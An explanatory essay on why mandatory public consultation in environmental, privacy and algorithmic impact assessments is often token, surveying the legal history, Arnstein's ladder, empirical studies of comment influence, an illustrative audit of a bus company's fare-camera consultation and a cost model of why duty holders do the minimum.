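# Why mandatory consultation in technology governance is often empty, and what makes it substantive

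## What a consultation duty is and where it came from

A consultation duty is a legal or policy rule that requires a body to seek outsiders' views before it makes a decision. Such duties entered environmental law around 1970. Privacy regulators began to borrow the approach in the 1990s, and governments applied it to their own algorithms from about 2019. The question of whether to require consultation now arises over the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The duty holder is the company or public body that must consult. The affected people are those who bear a decision's consequences, whether or not they use or buy the product.

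A duty holder can comply fully with such a rule and learn nothing. In an invented example, a county housing office wants software that ranks applicants for public flats, and county rules say it must consult residents before the software goes into use. The office signs a five-year contract in March. In May it posts a 140-page technical description on its website, allows three weeks for comments and holds one meeting on a Tuesday morning. Eleven people come, and most ask why families with irregular incomes score so low. An official thanks them and writes the question down. The software goes into use in June exactly as the vendor delivered it, and the office accurately records that consultation took place.

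### The stages of an impact assessment

Most of the duties at issue here sit inside an impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects that somebody must finish before anyone approves the project. The oldest and commonest kind is the environmental impact assessment (EIA). Yang (2019), in *The Emergence of the Environmental Impact Assessment Duty*, describes how one usually runs, and with monitoring added at the end the order is this:

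1. Screening. An agency asks whether the project could have significant effects. If it could not, the agency writes a short document and the process stops there.
2. Scoping. The agency settles which effects to study, including indirect and cumulative ones, and which alternatives to compare with the project.
3. Draft report. The agency, or consultants working for the developer, collect the data and write up the analysis.
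4. Consultation. The public reads the draft and comments on it.
5. Decision. An authority approves the project, changes it or refuses it.
6. Monitoring. Someone checks whether the real effects match the forecast and whether the developer keeps its promises.

UN Environment's *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018), a review of national laws across the world, found that public participation was mostly limited to two of these points, scoping and review of the report. Scoping is probably the more valuable, because that is when the agency fixes the list of alternatives. A resident who first hears of a proposed road at the draft stage can argue about noise barriers, but by then the agency has already decided whether to consider a railway instead.

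The split between steps 3 and 5 matters just as much. Developers often pay for the study themselves, and *Strengthening the independence of environmental protection agencies* (Zakaria, 2024) describes the bias and corruption that can result. But a public authority generally makes the final decision. A resident who cannot persuade the developer may therefore still persuade the authority, and the developer, who needs the authority's approval, has a reason to deal with the objection beforehand.

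### From environmental statements to algorithms

The model for consultation duties is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), whose most important clause was added almost by accident. Earlier versions of the bill dealt mainly with creating a Council on Environmental Quality. Then Lynton Caldwell, a professor at Indiana University, told a Senate hearing that federal agencies should have to make environmental "findings". Congress turned his suggestion into a requirement for a "detailed statement" on the effects of every major federal action and the alternatives to it. Yang calls the requirement an "afterthought" and cites commentators who doubt that Congress understood what it had enacted.

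American courts then interpreted NEPA's clause to control how an agency decides, but not which option it chooses. A judge can stop a project if the agency has not prepared a statement, but an agency that has prepared one need not choose the greenest option. The agency responsible for the statement often also makes the decision, so much of the outside pressure under the original American law comes from the courts. The legal scholar Oliver Houck, whom Yang quotes, thought the written statement mattered less than what came before it, when agencies had to gather information, listen, and fear what other agencies, campaigners, the press and judges might do.

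Yang surveyed 197 jurisdictions and found a duty to conduct an environmental impact assessment (EIA) in at least 183 of them, about 93%. The 1992 Rio Declaration calls for assessment of harmful activities that are "subject to a decision of a competent national authority", which assumes that an authority has power over the project. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an EIA where an industrial project risks serious harm across a border (Collins 2021, *Public Participation in Environmental Impact Assessments for Foreign Investment Projects*). It also held that each state decides what the assessment must contain. The amount of consultation required therefore varies a great deal from country to country.

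Privacy was the next field to take up the idea. Clarke's (2009) history of the privacy impact assessment (PIA) traces it partly to environmental statements and notes that people first conceived of a privacy statement as a condition for approving a project. In 1977, a US federal commission had complained that American privacy law offered "no vehicle" for asking whether a given record-keeping system should exist at all. An approving authority answers that question, but most later schemes did not provide one.

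By the mid-1990s, privacy commissioners and a few specialists in Canada, New Zealand and Australia were promoting privacy impact assessments (PIAs). From June 1998, Ontario required a completed PIA before a government computing project's plan could go to Cabinet for approval. British Columbia made PIAs compulsory for its agencies in 2002, but limited them to checking whether a project complied with the province's privacy act. Clarke is most critical of US federal agencies, whose assessments he calls PIAs "in name only" and describes as compliance checklists. He favors PIAs and his writing shows it, but he bases this criticism on what the agencies' guidelines required.

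Europe started from a stronger position. A 1995 directive told member states to have risky data processing examined before it began, and about 17 of them wrote this "prior checking" into law, though unevenly. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, gives most of this work to the organisation that wants to use the data, which must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk uses. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) notes that, unlike under the environmental model, the organisation does not have to share a DPIA with the public and no outside researcher reviews it. The organisation must consult the data protection authority if its own assessment finds the risk high. The regulation also has a qualified clause on seeking the views of the people whose data are at stake, but ordinarily the same organisation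 proposes, assesses and approves the project.

Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) for government systems, openly modelled on the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). An agency would publish its own assessment before acquiring a system, take public comments, and face a challenge before an oversight body or a court if the assessment was inadequate. The proposal includes the challenge stage because, without oversight, an AIA could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". The agency would repeat the assessment regularly, for instance every two years. The proposal covers systems however the agency acquires them, because the data company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it harder for the city council to notice.

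Canada adopted the name but little else. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), in force since April 2019, a federal department fills in a questionnaire that places its system on one of four impact levels. The department must consult its lawyers and, from level II upwards, either consult outside experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It does not have to consult the people its system makes decisions about. The directive entitles those people to notices and explanations, and to challenge a decision afterwards. Systems at levels I and II need no approval, those at level III need approval from the department's own head, and only those at level IV need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

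The questionnaire does have a section on consultation, but a department can consult nobody and still qualify for a lower risk score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its version of May 2026, a department can earn 77 points for measures that reduce risk, 10 of them for consultation. A department with at least 80% of the points, or 62, takes 15% off its risk score, and one that consulted nobody can still earn 67. Suppose its system has a raw risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which is level III and requires approval from the head of the department. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which is level II and does not require that approval. The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring answer wherever they do not know the answer, so a risk that only the affected people could have told them about is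 scored as a small one.

These later schemes dropped much of NEPA's process, including the public draft and, mostly, the comparison with alternatives. Losing the outside authority did the most damage. A developer who needs a permit has to care what residents tell the permitting office, while a department that approves its own software at level II can decline the same objections, if it hears them at all. The original environmental process has critics too, and Zakaria reports that some see EIAs as a fig leaf that lets officials say they have accounted for the damage and then press ahead.

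### Arnstein's ladder

That criticism is older than most of the laws. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which people who study public involvement still argue with, was published in 1969 by Sherry Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. She ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, manage people while appearing to involve them. She calls the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because citizens may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens can bargain or decide only in the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

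Her central claim is that taking part without any shift in power is "an empty and frustrating process" for people without power. She argues that it is worse than useless to them because it lets officials say they considered every side. She thought inviting opinions could be a legitimate step towards something better, but when it is the only step, officials end up measuring participation by how many people attend meetings, take brochures home or answer a questionnaire.

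Arnstein acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs, that neither officials nor the poor are a single bloc, and that the ladder leaves out the obstacles to real participation, such as racism among officials and the difficulty of organising a distrustful neighbourhood. The ladder is also of limited use for assessing consultation duties. Nearly every such duty sits on the fourth rung by design, because the duty holder asks and then decides. The ladder shows that this is a weak form of participation, but it can't be used to distinguish a good consultation from a bad one.

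### Three purposes and three tests

Telling them apart requires knowing what the consultation was for. Defenders of consultation give three main reasons for it, and a consultation can satisfy one but not another.

Better information is the least controversial purpose of consultation. Residents know things about a place, or about how a benefits office really works, that no consultant's model contains. Consultation serves this purpose when the duty holder learns something relevant and changes its analysis to match. Turnout is a poor measure of this, because a survey with plenty of respondents can still produce bad information. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wishes. Most had no idea what else was possible, and she suggests they might not have ranked playgrounds so high if they had known that a free health insurance plan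 was an option.

The second purpose is to protect the people who will bear the consequences. The *PIA code of practice* (2014) from the ICO, the UK privacy regulator, says an assessment involves working with the people affected "to identify and reduce privacy risks". Consultation achieves this purpose if it reduces the harm to them. Arnstein's account of a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, shows that people can appear to consent without being protected. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the city proposed four small playgrounds for the white part and two for the black part. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical explanation of land costs that most residents could not follow. The elected citizens then endorsed the plan, although federal observers could see that a fairer split was affordable.

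The third purpose is legitimacy. *Environmental Review and Decision Making* describes EIA as a way to legitimise government decisions by grounding them in public review. The test is whether people, above all those who lose, accept that the body reached its decision fairly. A consultation can pass this test without changing the plan, if the reasons are good and people can see them. Legitimacy is also the easiest purpose to fake, because a duty holder can point to the meeting and the endorsement, as Providence could. Some scholars go further and hold, in Collins's summary, that taking part is its own reward, whatever the outcome. Almost any consultation succeeds on that view, so it is a poor guide for judging one.

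### Absent, token and substantive consultation

Absent consultation is consultation that a rule requires but that does not happen. The invented housing office would be an example if it had labelled the software a routine upgrade and asked no one. A Canadian department that automates benefit claims without first speaking to claimants would not be, because the federal directive does not require it to speak to them. The department has not breached the directive, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the duty.

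Consultation is token when it takes place but could not have changed the decision. Arnstein gives a case from New Haven, Connecticut, where officials drafted a proposal for a Model Cities grant and then called some 300 residents to a meeting about it. When residents asked why they had had no part in the drafting, the director replied that they would be involved once the planning money arrived. He then called for a show of hands on each component, asking, for instance, who was in favour of a health clinic. An observer in the audience compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A vote on those terms could not have given the officials a reason to do anything different. The meeting did not earn them legitimacy either, since the residents, who had seen many such meetings, went on to demand control of the programme.

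Consultation is substantive when it happens while the decision is still open, gives people enough information to judge that decision, and produces responses that the duty holder weighs and that could change what it does. Planners in Denver, also working on Model Cities, assumed that poor residents overpaid at local shops because they "badly needed consumer education". The residents explained that the shopkeepers overcharged but also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped consumer education and agreed to set up credit institutions in the neighbourhood instead.

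The Denver case fits poorly with a strict reading of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein puts Denver and New Haven on the same rung, and residents had no more formal power in Denver than in New Haven, yet the Denver residents changed the plan. They had no assurance that they would, because the result depended on the planners' willingness to be corrected. Consultation can also be substantive when the plan stays the same. If the Denver planners had checked what residents told them, found good reasons to keep the classes and explained those reasons, the consultation would still have been substantive, though an outsider would have found it much harder to distinguish from New Haven's.

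## How to tell whether a consultation was real, and what the measurements show

Outsiders cannot watch planners change their minds, so they have to use the evidence a consultation leaves behind to tell whether it was more like Denver's or New Haven's. Researchers mostly use four methods. They count how many assessments record any consultation, compare the draft with the final decision, trace what happened to individual comments, or compare projects that were subject to the duty to consult with similar projects that were not. Their results conflict, partly because each method misses something different.

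### Counting the records

The easiest method is to count how many assessments mention talking to the affected people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how the EU's own institutions use personal data, did this in 2024 with data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that only three of the 79 DPIAs, just under 4%, documented any consultation of representatives of the people whose data the institution would use.

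The 79 DPIAs were not a random sample. The EDPS wrote to 72 institutions and asked most of them for their last two DPIAs, but it asked for ten each from the European Commission, the European Parliament and the secretariat of the Council. These requests could have produced up to 168 DPIAs but produced fewer than half that number, largely because 31 institutions had never carried out a DPIA or had none that fitted the request. Asking for the most recent ones did at least make it harder for an institution to send only its best work.

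The request also covered only cases in which the institution had decided not to consult the EDPS. This excludes the riskiest projects, which institutions should refer to the EDPS, although García Sánchez says institutions referred very few. The EDPS also left out police and criminal justice work, such as Europol's. Institutions had completed 242 DPIAs since 2018, so the sample is about a third of the total.

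Some consultations may have gone unrecorded, but poor record-keeping can explain only part of the low count. Record-keeping was poor, since just 45 of the 79 DPIAs documented any input from the institution's own data protection officer, whose advice the institution is supposed to seek. If the officer took part in all 79 cases, and institutions recorded outside consultation at the same rate, the three records would represent only about five consultations.

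A harder problem is that the duty to seek these people's views applies only where appropriate. Some of the other 76 DPIAs may describe cases where nobody needed to ask, such as a minor change to a payroll system, and a simple count doesn't separate those from the real breaches.

*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) asked practitioners and found a higher figure. Five of its 29 respondents (17%) said that representatives of the people concerned take part in their organisation's DPIAs. The study recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn, which probably attracted people who take DPIAs seriously. It also asked about general practice, so a firm that involves outsiders in one DPIA out of ten could still answer yes. The 17% and the 4% measure different things, but both are low.

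Counting records can also make a token consultation look real. In India, an expert committee reviews each large mine's application after the company has held a public hearing. Pande and Sudarshan (2019), in *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process*, found that the committees' minutes typically contain one stock sentence, "The issues raised during Public Hearing were discussed during the meeting". Anyone counting records would count each of these as a consultation. The minutes of a January 2015 meeting are more informative. They list what people had said about one mine, including damage to farmland, truck accidents and effects on children, and record that the committee told the company to submit a revised plan.

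It is a mistake to measure consultation on algorithmic systems by counting only the projects that advertise participation. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 AI projects in which outsiders had some influence. They most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. The atlas is useful for finding examples, but it can't be used to estimate how common consultation is, because it includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence them.

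Measuring how often consultation happens requires a list that includes systems that had no consultation. Possible lists include Canada's published algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), the US federal government's inventories of its AI systems, and the risk reports that very large online platforms produce under the EU's Digital Services Act. Departments earn points on the Canadian form for saying they consulted, so anyone counting those forms should also check whether they consulted anyone besides lawyers and professors.

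### Comparing the draft with the final decision

If people's comments matter, the final version of a plan should differ from the draft they commented on. *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) tested this on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies prepare under NEPA. The researchers found 47 water and energy projects in California with a final statement issued between 2012 and 2017, and could get the draft, the comments and the final statement for 27 of them.

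The average draft ran to 630 pages, so instead of reading everything by hand, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise whether a sentence was about any of seven topics: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, aesthetics, social and cultural effects, or climate change. They calculated each topic's share of the classified sentences in the draft, the comments and the final version. If residents had written mostly about water and the agency had taken them seriously, water's share should have grown from the draft to the final version.

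The final statements kept almost exactly the same balance of topics as the drafts, although the comments often stressed quite different topics. None of the seven topics changed by a statistically significant amount. The final versions were 30 pages longer on average, but the added text did not shift the balance toward the topics that the comments stressed.

This is weaker evidence against consultation than it looks. If a draft spent 200 sentences explaining why a dam will not harm the local salmon, and the final version spent 200 explaining that it will wipe them out, the method would score the two as identical. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge this, but say they saw no such reversals in the cases they read themselves. They also left out the appendices in which agencies reply to comments, because they wanted to know whether the comments had changed the main analysis.

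Comparing the draft with the final version also misses whatever happened before the draft. Agencies ask for views at the scoping stage, and after 50 years of NEPA their staff can guess what people will object to. An agency that listened early and fixed the problems would publish a good draft and then change very little, so it would score low on this method despite having listened. A cynical duty holder could also put something outrageous in the draft, then remove it and call the removal a concession.

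*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) looked at what agencies decided and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of 108 impact statements spanning 22 years. Agencies modified the alternatives under consideration in 78 cases and credited the comments in 69 of those. They changed the plans for limiting damage in 45 cases and credited the comments every time. Agencies switched to a different preferred alternative much less often. The abstract is inconsistent about how often comments led to a switch. It gives 11% in one place, but elsewhere it reports 21 switches in 104 statements, all credited to comments, which would be 20%.

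Both findings could be true. An agency can add a fish ladder or move a transmission line away from a school in one paragraph, which would barely affect the proportions Ulibarri and colleagues measured. The changes Stava and colleagues counted matter more for judging consultation, because residents care about what gets built rather than how many sentences discuss water.

Ulibarri and colleagues relied on the agencies' own explanations, which is a weakness. An agency has an incentive to credit the public for a change that its engineers or budget had already forced, because this makes the process look responsive. Agencies that always give this reason should be read with some scepticism. "Public" comments also come from many sources besides the affected people, and Ulibarri and colleagues cite research that found a skew towards business interests and away from individual citizens. Even after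 a generous discount for these problems, 62% is too high to support the claim that comment periods never change anything, though they usually change details.

Both studies describe American procedures that agencies have since begun to rewrite, so their figures may not hold under the new rules. In 2025 more than 200 organisations objected to changes at over a dozen federal agencies, according to *Conservation, Environmental Justice, Tribal, and Civil Rights Organizations Submit Comment Letter* by Earthjustice, a campaign group that opposes the changes.

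### Following individual comments

A more laborious method starts from the comments. The researcher lists what people asked for, finds the agency's reply to each point, and checks whether the plan changed. According to *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, if a draft does not mention an issue, activists raise it, and the final policy deals with it, this may be evidence that the pressure worked. But a court ruling or a new minister could have caused the same change in the same months.

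Eckerd's 2014 study of American impact statements, summarised by Ulibarri and colleagues, found that agencies gave more than half of all comments only a minimal acknowledgement. At some agencies the share reached 80%. Organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive answer. This may be because groups write better comments, with data and references to the law. But a resident who knows that the bridge floods every spring also has useful information, and no lawyer to put it in the right form.

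What people asked for also matters. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* studied comments on prominent US federal regulations, which go through a similar comment process. Requests to clarify the wording led to a change more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. An agency could therefore report a respectable acceptance rate even if most of the changes it made only clarified the wording.

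Shapiro also found that agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed the policy in response. The agencies were probably writing for a judge who might later read the file. Auditors therefore can't rely on the length of a response document to measure an agency's willingness to change its policy, because long replies may reflect fear of litigation.

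*Public participation prior to and during the EIA process* (Schoeman, 2017) applied a version of this method to three projects of South Africa's state transport company, Transnet: a fuel pipeline, deeper berths at the port of Durban and a rail link to Swaziland. Schoeman traced the public's concerns through the assessment documents and into the final authorisations, and surveyed people about the process. The public had "limited, if any" influence on the final decision. This finding is more believable because Transnet paid for the research and is unlikely to have wanted such a result.

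When tracing comments, it is better to count distinct points than submissions, and to note how many people raised each point. Five thousand copies of the same email make one point, while a single letter from a fishermen's cooperative may make thirty. Counting submissions makes an agency appear to have ignored thousands of people if it rejects one popular demand, or to have satisfied them all if it accepts it.

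### Comparing projects with and without a hearing

None of the methods so far can show what would have happened without the consultation. For that, researchers need similar projects that did not have to consult, which are hard to find because laws usually require consultation for the large and dangerous ones. If researchers compared a huge mine that held a hearing with a small quarry that did not, most of the difference in damage would come from the size of the projects.

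Pande and Sudarshan avoided this problem by using a change in India's mining rules. Under the 1994 rules, any mine larger than five hectares needed environmental clearance from the central government, but only mines larger than 25 hectares had to hold a public hearing first. On 14 September 2006 the government extended the hearing requirement to the smaller mines. Among mines between five and 50 hectares, those up to 25 hectares therefore became subject to a requirement that already applied to the larger ones.

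| Size of mine | Applied before the reform | Applied after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 hectares | No hearing | Hearing |
| 25 to 50 hectares | Hearing | Hearing |

The reform changed several other things at the same time, such as bringing in expert committees, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the small mines would mix up the effect of hearings with everything else. But the other changes applied to both groups. The researchers could therefore use the larger mines to estimate what would have happened to the small ones anyway. This is called a difference-in-differences design, and the calculation is short:

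effect of the hearing rule = (change among small mines) − (change among larger mines)

For example, the time the ministry took to clear applications fell by about 31% for larger mines after the reform but by only about 10% for small mines, adjusting for factors such as a mine's output and the length of the ministry's queue. The difference suggests that the new hearing rule made clearance roughly 30% slower than it would otherwise have been.

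But that estimate is very uncertain. The range within two standard errors runs from about 12% faster to nearly twice as slow, and since it includes zero, Pande and Sudarshan report no significant effect. They also found no significant effect on the mines' reported costs, on vegetation, on air or water pollution, or on whether companies illegally cleared the forest before they had permission. One check, restricted to mines of 10 to 40 hectares, showed a large effect on costs, but they regard it as a fluke.

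The study was too small to show that hearings do nothing. It included only 134 mines, 68 small and 66 larger. The percentages reported for the larger mines imply that just 16 of them applied before the reform, so one of the four groups being compared has only 16 mines. The researchers calculated that if hearings had shortened clearance by 20%, a sample of this size would have detected the effect only about one time in three.

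The measurements were also rough. The figure for clearance time excludes the hearing, because it starts afterwards, when the company sends its finished assessment to the ministry. Companies reported their own costs and often rounded them. The nearest water monitor could be far from the mine and downstream of other mines. For air pollution, the researchers used satellite estimates for the square kilometre around each site. When they tested this measure on the full set of mines, particle pollution rose by only about a tenth of one percent after a mine got its clearance. The measure barely detected the mines themselves, so it could not have detected an effect of the hearings.

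The vegetation data were better, since satellites clearly detected mines stripping the land after clearance. But the researchers compared conditions two years before clearance with conditions two years after, which would miss slower effects. They also had no data on jobs, schools or health centres, which villagers might have won at a hearing.

Some companies also avoided the test altogether. Mines below five hectares needed no clearance until the Supreme Court changed this in 2012. Between 2006 and 2007 the number of new leases for mines of five to 15 hectares fell by 73, while the number for mines below five hectares rose by 242, as one would expect if companies were splitting a 15-hectare mine into three small ones. If the most harmful projects escaped this way, the small mines left in the study would have looked cleaner than they should, which could have hidden or distorted an effect.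 The researchers saw much less sign of companies adjusting mine sizes around the 25-hectare line, on which their comparison depends.

Pande and Sudarshan could not check whether each company had published its assessment in time or held its hearing somewhere villagers could reach, and they cite press reports and other accounts suggesting that many did not. Companies held the hearings after drafting their assessments. The authorities rejected fewer than one in a thousand projects in the application records the researchers collected, so villagers who opposed a mine outright had almost no chance of stopping it, whatever they said.

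The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that adding a formal hearing to a process like this one makes a large difference to the environment within two years. It doesn't provide evidence about substantive consultation, which may have been rare among these mines. The design is still the best of the four and is worth repeating wherever a law sets a size threshold for consultation and decent records exist for cases above and below it.

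### Evidence that participation helps

The strongest case for participation comes from research on processes that go well beyond a comment period. In 2008, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed public participation in environmental decisions. Ulibarri and colleagues cite this review for its conclusion that the quality of the results depends substantially on the process, and that participation should be more than "merely a formal procedural requirement". They also cite studies in which plans made with the people concerned were more comprehensive, less likely to overlook important environmental problems, and easier to carry out.

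It matters that this comes from researchers whose own result was negative. They doubt that an open comment period, held late and on a finished draft, is enough to improve a decision, but they do not think participation is useless. Their view fits the Indian result reasonably well, as well as the finding that American comments more often change the details than the choice itself.

It is hard to infer cause and effect from the favourable studies. An agency that runs a careful, early and well-funded consultation is probably competent in other ways, and might have made a good decision without consulting anyone. Agencies that consult badly may also do bad engineering. Separating the effect of consultation from that of general competence would require assigning better consultation to some projects and not others, or finding a rule that did so more or less by accident, as India's did for hearings.

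Mnengwane (2014), in *The effectiveness of public participation in Environmental Impact Assessment*, surveyed members of the public who had taken part in South African assessments, the consultants who run them and the officials who decide on them, and also examined three cases. Mnengwane concluded that participation is "not purely a paper exercise" and does improve decisions, although there were widespread concerns about how the alternatives were selected.

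Surveys like this are good for measuring whether people thought a process was fair, which is most of what legitimacy means, but less good for measuring whether it changed anything. Consultants and officials are reporting on their own work, and a resident who saw the plan change has no way to know why. Schoeman's later study at the same university followed the concerns into the final authorisations and found much less influence. The two studies covered different projects, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but Schoeman's method is better for determining whether the public affected the decision.

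### Auditing one consultation

Someone judging a single consultation can't run a regression, but can use parts of each method. In an invented example, a city bus company wants cameras with software that spots passengers who have not paid. City rules require it to consult passengers before it decides. On 3 February it publishes a draft plan to put cameras on all 400 buses, keep images for 30 days, and send an automatic fine by post to anyone the software flags. It accepts comments until 17 March and receives 86 submissions. On 12 May the board approves a final plan that still covers all 400 buses but keeps images for only seven days and has an inspector check each case before a fine goes out.

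The company reports that it "received 86 submissions and adopted 40% of the suggestions". An auditor first reduces the submissions to 20 distinct points, then sorts them by what the submitters asked for and what happened.

| What people asked for | Points | Plan changed | Refused with reasons | Refused without reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Different terms of use | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
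| A smaller project, or none | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The 40% is correct, since the company changed the plan on eight of the 20 points, but six of those changes only made the wording clearer. Of the 12 points that asked for a real change, the company accepted two (17%), which were the shorter storage period and the inspector.

Next the auditor checks documents from outside the consultation to see whether the company would have made those two changes anyway. In a letter dated 28 January, the privacy regulator had already told the company to delete images after seven days. The company then published a draft that said 30 days and later credited passengers with the reduction. The idea for the inspector, by contrast, first appears in a submission from a disabled passengers' group, whose members' travel passes often fail to register on the card reader. The minutes of a management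 meeting on 9 April show that managers discussed the submission, estimated the cost of the extra staff and recommended the change.

The auditor also looks at two neighbouring bus companies that use the same software but had no duty to consult. Both send fines automatically. Two companies are weak evidence, but if both had also used inspectors, the auditor would have had to ask whether the supplier simply recommends them.

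The company refused the remaining three points, all about the size of the project, without giving reasons. It refused them because it had already committed to cameras on all 400 buses. It had signed the supplier's contract on 20 January, two weeks before it published the draft, and had no right to cancel, so nothing that passengers wrote could have reduced the number.

So whether the consultation was real depends on the issue. It was token on the number of buses, because the company had already committed itself. There is no sign that passengers influenced the storage period, which the regulator had settled beforehand. The consultation was substantive on the fines, because the question was open and the company weighed what the group had told it and changed the plan. The auditor should report the three findings separately. Without the contract and the regulator's letter, neither of which was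 in the company's consultation report, the auditor would have missed the first two.

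## Why duty holders do the minimum

A desire to keep costs down could easily lead a company to sign its contract before asking passengers anything, as the bus company did, even without arrogance or bad planning. A small model with purely illustrative figures shows why. It starts before the contract is signed, when the company must still choose between a token consultation and a substantive one.

### What each kind of consultation costs

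A token consultation costs the company €20,000, which buys a web page, a hall for an evening and a consultant to write the report. A substantive one costs €200,000, because staff have to explain the software to passengers, visit disability groups and work through what people say. It could also change the project. If there is a one in four chance of changes that cost €2 million, the expected cost is €500,000. The company gets something back, since passengers know things it doesn't, such as which card readers fail, and this information is worth €100,000 to it. The extra cost of consulting properly is therefore:

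(200,000 + 500,000 − 100,000) − 20,000 = €580,000

Most of the cost of a substantive consultation comes from the chance that passengers will raise a valid point that is expensive to act on. Without any sanction, the consultation would pay for itself only if the passengers' information were worth more than €680,000 to the company.

Now suppose that a court can reject the consultation, and that a rejection costs the company €5 million in delay and wasted work. A substantive consultation pays if:

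fall in the chance of rejection × 5,000,000 > 580,000

The chance of rejection has to fall by more than 11.6 percentage points. Whether it does depends on how well the court can tell the two kinds of consultation apart.

| Cost of the sanction | Chance after token consultation | Chance after substantive consultation | Expected saving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 30% | 10% | €1,000,000 | Substantive |
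| €5 million | 15% | 10% | €250,000 | Token |
| €5 million | 10% | 10% | €0 | Token |
| €50,000 (a reprimand) | 100% | 0% | €50,000 | Token |

In the last row, the regulator can only issue a reprimand, which costs the company €50,000 in lawyers' time and embarrassment. Even though this regulator catches every token consultation and never reprimands a company that consulted properly, the company saves €530,000 by accepting the reprimand. It would also save money by accepting any other sanction that costs it less than €580,000.

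A weak sanction such as a reprimand can still lead a company to hold a token consultation, but not a substantive one. Skipping the token consultation saves only €20,000, so holding it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a reprimand by more than 40 percentage points.

Raising the penalty doesn't help in the third row either, because the court rejects both kinds of consultation equally often. The company has no reason to spend more on the better kind, even if a rejection costs €50 million.

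This calculation leaves out the passengers' gains. Suppose the changes would on average spare them €2 million in wrongful fines. The city as a whole would be better off with a substantive consultation, but the company would pay for it and the passengers would get most of the benefit.

### Decoupling

Few managers do this calculation, and an organisation can end up with token consultation without anyone choosing it. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. An organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and procedures, often has little to do with its daily work. Organisations adopt many of these structures because everyone around them regards the structures as proper, and having them makes an organisation look responsible and helps it attract money and support.

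Sometimes the structures get in the way of the work. If an organisation enforced its rules strictly, it would expose every conflict between the rules and the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations "decouple" the two instead. The organisations keep the structure, let staff work as they see fit, and avoid collecting evidence about whether the structure achieves anything. According to Meyer and Rowan, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

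In a decoupled consultation, the bus company might give the job to its communications department, which has its own budget and reports how many meetings it held. The engineers have a separate deadline and never see the submissions. Nothing passengers say can reach anyone who could change the cameras, so the company has spent its €20,000 and largely removed the €500,000 risk.

Nobody in this story has lied. Meyer and Rowan say that the good faith such ceremonies produce is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. Asking the communications department whether it takes consultation seriously would therefore reveal very little, so a better test would be to ask the engineers what passengers said.

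Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and examples but did not test them on data. Their theory predicts that decoupling should be worst where outsiders can't easily judge the product. They point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A consultation, like the graduate, is hard for outsiders to judge. The minutes of India's mining committees use a stock sentence to record that a hearing's issues "were discussed", as one would expect from a decoupled process.

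### Courts that accept the structure as proof

Decoupling would be risky if courts checked how formal structures worked in practice. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied whether American courts did so in employment discrimination cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little detail on how to comply, so they set up grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and equal opportunity offices. Once these became normal, judges began to treat them as signs of compliance. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations the law was supposed to control ended up shaping its meaning.

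Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the structures worked. Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when the judge had reasoned this way. The pattern was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so a political preference for employers is an unlikely explanation. Some of the link may still arise because judges are quicker to trust a grievance procedure when the employee's case already looks weak.

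In the model, this kind of deference removes the reason to consult well. Suppose a court rejects 30% of projects with no consultation and 5% of projects with any consultation, good or bad. Token consultation costs €20,000 and saves an expected €1.25 million. Substantive consultation costs another €580,000 and doesn't lower the risk any further.

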